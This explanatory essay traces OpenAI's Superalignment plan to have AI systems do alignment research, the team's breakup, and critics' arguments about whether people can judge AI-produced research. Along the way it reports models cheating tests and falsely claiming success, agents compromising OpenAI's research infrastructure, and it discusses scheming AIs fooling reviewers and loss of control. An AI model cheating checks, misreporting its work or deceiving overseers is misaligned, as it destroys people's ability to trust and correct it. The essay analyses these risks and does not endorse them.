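# Using AI systems to do alignment research: OpenAI's Superalignment plan and its critics

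## What was OpenAI's plan, and what happened to the team that was to carry it out?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In much alignment research, researchers train a model, look for behaviour that nobody wanted, change the training and try again. In 2022 a group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that AI systems should eventually do most of this research. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to pursue the idea in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024. By late 2026 both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were working towards an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human help.

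The proposal grew out of a weakness in OpenAI's main alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the highly rated ones. This worked well on the models of the time. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, a language model trained this way, to a model a hundred times larger without this training. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for the initial training of GPT-3, an earlier language model.

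But RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Few people could find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model rewarded for raters' approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. "Scalable oversight" is researchers' term for methods, often using AI assistants, of judging AI work that people cannot judge unaided.

### The case for automating the research

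Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought that people today can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment might be beyond them. So he looked for a smaller goal that could still lead to a solution. He called it a "minimal viable product for alignment", meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. The term comes from software start-ups, where a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that already does its job.

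Leike argued that a shortage of talent was holding alignment research back, since in 2022 the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. An AI system could relieve the shortage without being cleverer than the best human experts, because software works faster than a person and runs in many copies. It could offer a million ideas where a person offers a handful, and people could then pick out the best, provided that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one, as Leike believed. An organisation could then get more alignment research done by spending money on computing power, instead of waiting for new researchers to learn the trade. The first system would only have to help align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help with the next, rather than solve the whole problem itself.

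Leike expected this first system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one because it could do its job without acting in the outside world or using the open internet. It also did not have to output everything it had learned, as long as its output was sometimes useful.

He also named the main drawback. Most of the hours in experimental alignment research go on the same chores as in any machine-learning research, so a system that does them for alignment researchers will also do them for people making AI more powerful, and might even help them more. In 2022 he answered that this automation would come anyway. A year later, in an interview with Daniel Filan (Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), he added that alignment stood to gain more from it, because far fewer people worked on alignment than on making AI more capable. That holds if automation adds about as much labour to one side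 as to the other. If companies instead divide the new machine labour the way they already divide their staff and chips, the ratio of labour between the two sides stays the same, and the outcome depends on how much computing power alignment gets.

In their August 2022 post, Leike, Schulman and Wu developed the idea into a research programme with three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI work, and training them to do alignment research. Human feedback was the existing method, and AI assistance was meant to keep it usable on harder tasks. For example, OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who were shown the criticisms found 50% more flaws. Leike, Schulman and Wu placed their long-term hope in the third pillar. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and thought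 finding one would be very difficult. They aimed instead to hand nearly all the intellectual labour to AI systems and keep people as reviewers.

For this they wanted "narrower" systems, with human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research requires. Language models seemed well suited because they had already learned a lot about human values from the internet and, right after their initial training, were not independent agents with goals of their own. This second point is less reassuring now that AI companies use agents for research, which developers train with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks by themselves.

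The post ended by listing the plan's limitations. It said the programme gave too little weight to robustness (whether a model behaves well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Using AI assistants for evaluation could magnify the assistants' own small biases and weaknesses. A sudden change in how AI works could make the lessons of models like InstructGPT useless. A good training signal would be necessary, but the hardest part of alignment might have little to do with finding one. The least capable model able to help might also already be too dangerous without proper alignment. Only this last possibility would stop the plan at its first step, and Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that their own systems would then be of little help.

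### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, Leike and OpenAI cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced that they would lead a team to carry out the proposal. They thought that superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best people in nearly every field, could arrive before 2030, and they admitted that OpenAI had no way of controlling one. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence in stages. Leike and Sutskever gave the team four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. To count as a success, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

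To align the automated researcher itself, the team would take three steps.

1. Develop a training method that scales. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on difficult tasks, and the team would study how a model's training on tasks that people can supervise carries over to tasks that they cannot.
2. Validate the resulting model, by automating the search both for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
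3. Stress-test the whole process, by training misaligned models on purpose and checking that the team's methods caught the worst of them.

The second step included robustness and interpretability, which the 2022 programme had neglected. The third was to try the same search for misalignment on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. When a search finds nothing, the model may be aligned or the search may be poor, and this test helps to tell which.

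OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) over the next four years to the problem of aligning superintelligence. Because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. The Superalignment team also had no exclusive claim to it. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to work on the problem too.

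Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over one type of task after another for the whole team, rather than replacing its members one by one. People would move to the tasks that were left. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of tasks, because the remaining human work limits how much the team can produce. If human time is the only limit and AI does a share *p* of the work, the same people can produce 1/(1 − *p*) times as much, however fast the AI is: ten times at 90%, a hundred times at 99%, and a thousand times at 99.9%.

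Leike divided the tasks into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the AI industry to automate anyway. The second was answering questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress in interpretability, and what to do after finishing a paper. Experts disagree about these questions, and Leike saw automating this second kind of work as his team's real job.

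Leike wanted to give AI systems small, self-contained tasks so that none would need to pursue a long-term goal. Filan pointed out that much of alignment research consists of working out what an aligned AI would require, and that it is hard to choose the next experiment well without the whole project in view. Leike replied that people could write the larger goal into the instructions and rate each suggestion as it arrived, rather than reward the system years later for how the project turned out. He conceded that this might produce a weaker researcher than training on final results. A chatbot with that handicap would lose customers, he said, but an in-house researcher only has to be useful, and the alternative is to hire more people. His answer addresses competition in the market but not competition within a company, where colleagues working on capabilities could use the stronger version and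 pull ahead.

In Leike's account, the first automated researchers would work out how to align the next version of themselves, not superintelligence. He supposed that the final solution would look very different from RLHF and hoped that it might include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has certain properties. People would stay involved throughout, even after they could no longer follow everything the systems did.

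### The break-up of the team

The team lasted ten months. It published research, including a December 2023 paper on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, also sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never came back to work and no longer helped direct the team.

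Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike posted "I resigned" the next day and gave his reasons in a thread on May 17. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted him as saying that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had long disagreed with its leadership about the company's core priorities. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", he wrote (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people who remained that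 it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman and Wu had also left by late August. All three people who wrote the August 2022 post had therefore left OpenAI within about two years of publishing it.

The sharpest dispute was over the 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received close to that amount. The team drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and when it asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. One of the sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Five sources said access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which left the team without the one person who had enough influence to argue for its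 share. Another disagreed, saying the problem had been there from the beginning.

These sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for their shares in the company, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former staff who criticised it. Their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. A later investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the *New Yorker* put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could have answered that the four years had barely begun, or that other teams' work counted towards the total. Even if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later, it dissolved the team, which it had called its main bet, before doing so.

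Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". The approach they described relied on rigorous testing and close feedback from models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI said the reorganisation folded the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keeping them apart. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that arrangement but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether it would give safety enough priority.

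All this is evidence about OpenAI as a sponsor, but most of it is not evidence about the plan itself. The team never built an automated alignment researcher, so it never learned whether one would work. Leike left over priorities and resources and went on to pursue the same plan at another company, so he probably still believed in it. The episode does bear on the plan's premise that compute can be turned into alignment research, because this requires whoever owns the compute to use it that way when products and more powerful models compete for the same chips. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not do so even after publicly promising to.

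### Where the plan continued

Leike moved to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he restated the plan almost unchanged. Under this plan, researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, and they do not have to align superintelligence directly. He now considered such a model "in sight", though he still called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and reading most of the transcripts they needed to check.

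He also reported an informal poll that gives a rough idea of how far AI could already stand in for scarce researchers. Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is a substantial share, but far smaller than the hundredfold gain of 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, tested the idea directly.

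OpenAI later returned to automating research, with a broader aim than alignment. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, announced goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The following June they tied the project to alignment, writing in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI would need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make sufficient progress on alignment. OpenAI now regarded such help as necessary, whereas Leike, who had since left the company, had argued in 2022 that it would be the practical route.

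On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. Its "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for the full automated researcher is March 2028, and it notes that such a system "can also be" a safety or alignment researcher. This reverses the emphasis of 2023, when Leike left general machine-learning work to the rest of the industry and gave his own team the questions specific to alignment. Automation has also progressed least on those higher-level questions. Very little of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

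The schedule has also slipped. Superalignment was supposed to use an automated researcher to solve the core problems by mid-2027. OpenAI now expects to have its automated researcher about eight months after that deadline.

The company also did not renew its promise of a fixed share of compute for alignment when it set out these plans. Its own figures suggest how quickly it can reassign compute. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on its most advanced models, the Astra class, and the compute allotted to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

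OpenAI has since become more openly worried. It admits that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. In July 2026, it halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) cited automated alignment research as one reason OpenAI was not putting more effort into mathematics, but he also believed that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

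Three days later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had backed much of Leike's original plan, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and judged that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

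OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is dated November 30, 2026. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) objected, in a piece of the same title, that limits that keep moving amount to no limits at all.

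## Can people tell good alignment research from bad when an AI produces it?

Leike's plan depends on his belief that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a model that points to a suspicious line in a large codebase. A programmer can check whether the bug is real much more easily than they could find it unaided. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists the relative ease of evaluation as one of five reasons for optimism.

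Commenters debated this premise when Leike posted *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Christiano called AI help with alignment "a significant part of my optimism about AI alignment", and thought it might eventually make his own work irrelevant.

But Christiano also gave reasons for people to keep doing the research themselves. AI systems might become dangerous before they become good at alignment, or stay worse than people at some parts of it. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, so an early start makes a larger effort possible later. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, people who find out early can respond better, for instance by not building dangerous systems. And if progress in alignment is hard to recognise, researchers who are good at alignment have a better chance of knowing what to train an AI to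 do. He rated getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing alignment research directly.

### Proposals that look good

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that Leike had ignored the main problem. Training that rewards an AI for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's problem, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for when someone optimises it hard. Here the measure is the reviewer's approval, which stands for research quality.

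Christiano answered that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he argued, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even without formal theorem statements. In other fields, where everything depends on complicated judgements, recognising good work is not much easier than producing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth replied that the fields where recognition is easy have precise formulations of their central concepts, which alignment still lacks. Christiano was not persuaded, arguing that people also recognise a good formulation much more easily than they find one.

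Another commenter illustrated the worry with numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. An AI that picks at random among the promising ones finds a correct one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the AI needs 100 more bits of selection for correctness, and selecting harder for appearance cannot supply them. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would pass the quick evaluation of a training run, and that 2¹⁵⁰ would survive five years of Christiano's attention. Even after that much scrutiny, only about one survivor in 10¹⁵ would be correct.

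These exponents are guesses, and the result holds only for an AI that picks at random. The commenter acknowledged that honest researchers explore only a tiny part of the persuasive proposals, and that most of that part is correct. The commenter also thought an AI might plausibly get the 100 bits it needs somehow. The example therefore estimates how much an AI's way of working must add to the reviewer's approval, but doesn't settle whether it can.

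Wentworth generalized the argument, claiming that any complicated extra requirement shrinks a large space of possibilities exponentially, so proposals that look good and are good must be exponentially rarer than proposals that look good. Christiano replied that the argument would count just as much against human proposals. He thought that imagining sociopathic human researchers would give better estimates than counting documents. In his view, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but soon becomes harder when the evaluation is long and informed critics can point out holes.

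Wentworth answered that a person who writes a proposal can inspect the thinking behind it, and so can trust the process as well as the result. People can also show others their reasoning, and a whole train of thought is harder for them to fake than a conclusion. An AI probably thinks very differently from people, so faking a human-looking train of thought might be easier for it than following one. This shifts the argument from counting to what people can learn about how an AI works. Christiano still thought it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux, and the exchange ended there.

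Leike joined in and distinguished two versions of his premise. In the strong version, unaided reviewers never accept a bad proposal. They may reject many good ones, but this is acceptable because more computing power can always generate more. If this version were true, RLHF would be enough for the first automated researcher, but Leike thought it unlikely. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

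An example with invented numbers shows how much the two versions differ. Suppose an AI offers a million ideas, of which 1,000 are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and only 1% of the bad ones. That leaves 900 good ideas and 9,990 bad ones. Most of the accepted ideas are bad, even though this reviewer may well be far better at recognising good ideas than at having them, as the weaker version requires. Further rounds of review would filter out the bad ideas if reviewers made different mistakes each time, but they would not catch a flaw that every reviewer misses.

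Human proposals face the same difficulty. One commenter pointed out that if evaluation were no easier than generation, people who found a good solution would struggle to convince anyone to use it. Another worried that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited cryptography. This commenter estimated that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher good, and added that even after that work nobody can prove AES secure. The reply was that people still recognise good ciphers, and attacks on them, more easily than they invent them.

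Another suggestion was to train a model to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for work that reviewers approve of. This removes the incentive to fool reviewers, and a model that copied good researchers at machine speed could still help a lot. But alignment is a young field with few examples to copy, and the model would also reproduce the mistakes in them.

### The client who cannot judge the expert

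Wentworth developed his side of the argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible.

Wentworth argued that when clients hire an expert for intellectual work they could not do themselves, a well-meaning expert may misunderstand what they want, and an unscrupulous one may hide problems. Clients often do not notice, so they do not get the chance to fix what went wrong. Choosing an expert also takes some expertise. Similarly, raters who cannot recognise expert thinking about alignment cannot reliably reward it in training.

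He gave an example that he considered cruder than the likely real cases. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model's answer involves no deception, only a prediction of what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is reassured, but an answer produced this way has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

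Making the AI more expert would not make up for the client's ignorance. Better interfaces might help, but their designers would have to know which mistakes to guard against. Wentworth therefore advised anyone who hoped to outsource alignment to learn more about it, especially about aligning systems much smarter than people. Even partial understanding would help. Christiano had recommended something similar the year before, so the two disagreed more about the odds of success than about what researchers should do.

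Readers objected that people often outsource work they cannot do themselves, since no chief executive could design a whole iPhone or airliner. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works because the buyer could have done any single piece of the job, wants a standardised product, or only needs to keep up appearances. He gave the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and had hired someone to write an app to track customers. His uncle could tell that the app was slow and buggy, but he could not tell competent developers from incompetent ones, and he could not afford to keep paying for apps until he got a good one.

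Another reader replied that President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon, and that non-experts can buy very difficult things if they can recognise success. The reader conceded that nobody has a test for success in alignment yet, and added that without one people cannot trust human solutions either. Wentworth saw this as a reason to study alignment, since understanding it better would give people a test.

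In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced the dispute to a broader difference in outlook. He believed that most of the goods in his house had faults he hadn't noticed but would have paid to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook, and he expected outsourced alignment research to go wrong in the same way. A reader objected that Christiano had claimed only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Someone who misses the flaws in a keyboard, the reader argued, would be unlikely to build a better one from scratch. Wentworth replied that one unverifiable property, such as whether a system secretly builds another AI, is enough to block outsourcing if people's survival depends on it.

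Both can be right. If evaluation is easier than generation, people working with AI can probably make more progress than people working alone. But whether they can safely act on the results depends on how reliable the evaluation is, and it can be easier than generation and still be unreliable. Wentworth himself thought outsourcing most alignment work had a real chance of succeeding, though he did not expect it to.

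### Training on flawed judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, applied the client's problem to training. He commented on a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer about how people might safely hand alignment over to AI. Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they can justifiably trust.

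Yudkowsky imagined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020, when by his account it expected artificial general intelligence around 2050. In his scenario, it wants an AI that would honestly tell it if this view rested on social conformity. But whenever it holds an essay contest for criticism of its views, its judges give the prize to someone who thinks the risk from AI is even smaller than Open Philanthropy does. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to please the judges, and Yudkowsky saw no way for it to learn better views than theirs. He said MIRI would face the same difficulty. Machine learning can use the ability to check solutions to train a system that produces them, but if the check is flawed, the system learns to exploit the flaws. Some readers objected that 2050 was only the middle of a very wide forecast, which is a fair correction but does not affect the argument.

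Clymer agreed that training models to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He proposed training them to imitate how people improve their views, then letting them work for much longer than people could. For example, an AI that reproduces three months of an expert's work could help build and check one that reproduces six months of it, and so on. His plan works only if none of these systems deceives its overseers. People would also have to judge whether an AI responds sensibly to new evidence, rather than whether its conclusions are right. That may be easier, but judges who reward conformity in essays might also reward it in reasoning.

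### Starting with research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a way to make progress before people can judge every kind of alignment research. He distinguished between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Researchers rely on both with human colleagues, because they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about AI systems, so they must check the work itself more thoroughly or find new ways to study how the systems behave and generalise.

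Alignment research varies a lot in how hard it is to check. Some of it improves a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Much of the rest is ordinary science, where people argue over what an experiment means but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith thought people had a strong record of judging such work, and a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue, and often keep disagreeing.

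Some alignment research is empirical, such as counting how often a model cheats on its tests or experimenting on a deliberately misaligned model. But researchers also need to imagine threats that do not exist yet, choose an overall strategy, and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith called research "conceptual" if neither experiments nor formal methods help much in evaluating it.

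He suggested automating the empirical research first and using it to help with the conceptual research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on interpretability, on how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another, and on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. If the experiments went well, people would have better tools for judging work that no experiment can test directly.

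Carlsmith only wanted the first automated researchers to match the best human experts, which makes their work easier to check than a superintelligence's would be. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build these researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test, although he assumed superintelligence would require such advances. He also expected AI companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because automating biology or product design requires it too. But that effort might come too late for alignment, where mistakes may also do more harm.

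A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted that empirical research separates so cleanly from conceptual research. Scientists often rely on assumptions they don't know they are making, and so measure something other than what they intend. Finding such an error takes conceptual work, even in an empirical field. Carlsmith's definition partly answers this objection, because he counts an idea as empirical if experiments can test it, however hard it was to think of. But someone has to suspect the assumption before anyone can test it, and reviewers who share the assumption are unlikely to suspect it.

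### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute made a related objection to plans like Carlsmith's. They argued that the research could lead developers to deploy a scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is scheming.

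In the programme Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps people assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. They worry more about an assessment that looks compelling but contains unnoticed errors than about researchers finding no way to align the new system, because in that case the researchers would know they had failed.

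They expect such errors mainly in what Leike has called fuzzy tasks. These lack the clear criterion of success found in crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus, are still easy to judge. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

Alignment research is often hard to assess because researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much a good result means. Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but later evidence often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and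 Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers might not discover a mistaken assessment until it has led to a catastrophe.

People doing alignment research by hand face the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than reviewers have time to read properly, and may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

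Bowkis and colleagues cite the behaviour of two models on impossible coding tasks as early signs of trouble. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results are good evidence that models produce misleading work, but weaker evidence that reviewers will miss it, since Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

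Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the papers wrongly, for example by treating related findings as independent. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten findings doubles the odds that it isn't scheming. If the findings are independent, they multiply those odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may count for little more than one finding, which alone would leave the probability at about 33%.

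Even a small doubt about the shared assumption makes the ten findings much weaker as combined evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case all ten findings would be favourable whether or not the system was scheming. Together, the findings then multiply the odds against scheming by only about ten, and the probability of scheming is still about 9%. More papers that rest on the same assumption would hardly lower that probability.

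AI agents make this problem worse because they may share training data and even weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Human reviewers also share biases. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers' use of the same interpretability technique, but others are not. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would leave people with less evidence to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's selection.

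This is a difficulty for Carlsmith's order of work. Empirical research can supply individual findings, but someone still has to judge what they show together, which he agreed is partly a conceptual task. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents to make this judgement, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they cannot measure whether it has unless they can judge the harder task. Or they could use scalable oversight to break the judgement into easier parts. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods, including debate, which co-author Geoffrey Irving helped to invent, lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

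Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could show how serious the problem is. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work in a field where experts already know the answers. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. In a third test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team with AI assistance would try to find them. Bowkis and colleagues did not run these experiments, so their prediction that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones rests mostly on argument.

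## Can an AI be capable enough to help and still safe enough to trust?

Even if people could check alignment research reliably, the AI producing it might not be safe to run. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. In early 2023 the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, asked him whether an almost superintelligent AI could tell people how to solve the problem. He answered that a superintelligence would know the solution, but that anyone who had built one that wanted to share it must already have solved alignment (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, 2023). He said developers were "hoping that the AI is going to do their homework for them" and faced a chicken-and-egg problem. A LessWrong user later summarized his position as the claim that AI cannot do our "alignment homework".

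Yudkowsky had a second argument, which also applies to the human-level researcher in Leike's plan. He considers alignment one of the hardest tasks to get an AI to do safely, because the AI has to understand AI technology, people, and the adversaries who might try to exploit it. An AI that designs nanotechnology can mostly keep to physics and chemistry, where people can also check its claims more easily. If Yudkowsky could get a powerful AI to help with anything, he would pick a narrow technical job that stopped the next developer from destroying the world. Leike expected an alignment researcher to be easier to align than a general-purpose AI. They could both be right, since Yudkowsky is comparing the alignment researcher with a narrower technical AI.

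Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives. He imagines that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple ideas that work. He worries that people will build dangerous systems before they find those ideas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that an AI no smarter than people would be as stuck on alignment as people are, and that developers could not trust a smarter one until they had solved alignment.

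Leike disputes the first half of this in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher can too, and people can follow its work because it is in their own field. A LessWrong commenter used similar reasoning to reach the less reassuring conclusion that AI can do alignment research only for people who could have done it themselves. A company that overlooks an important problem or ignores warning signs may continue to do so when its research gets faster.

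### Will AI be useful before it is dangerous?

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the order of events. In 2022 he argued that AI could become very useful for alignment, by proposing ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. But he gave roughly even odds that AI would speed up AI progress before it helped with alignment.

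Those odds matter because, as Leike had admitted, a system that helps alignment researchers may be even more useful to people making AI more powerful. Suppose that, at today's pace, two years separate the first AI that is useful for alignment from the first dangerous one. If AI makes general progress ten times faster, that gap shrinks to about ten weeks. Researchers still get two years' worth of alignment work done if their research also becomes ten times faster, but less than ten months' worth if it becomes only four times faster.

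Developers could compensate by slowing down. One LessWrong commenter guessed that properly using AI for alignment research might delay AI progress by two years in a typical case, and perhaps by much more. The commenter estimated about a 50% chance that people would accept a two-year delay for safety.

By 2026 the acceleration no longer looked remote. Leike wrote that AI systems had begun to improve their successors and that this might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15, 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer give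 much reassurance because, as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models did too well on them for the scores to be informative.

Christiano wrote in September 2026 that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. Two months later, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to their interview (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*), he saw a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He thought no current approach had better than even odds of letting people control such a system. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution while AI progress was accelerating.

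Christiano still relies on AI to do much of the alignment work, but he now expects it to have very little time. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal them, and a company that saw its models going wrong would no longer be able to slow down. He also argues that people might be unable to control a system trained entirely inside a data centre, which makes Leike's idea of isolating the first automated researcher from the outside world less reassuring.

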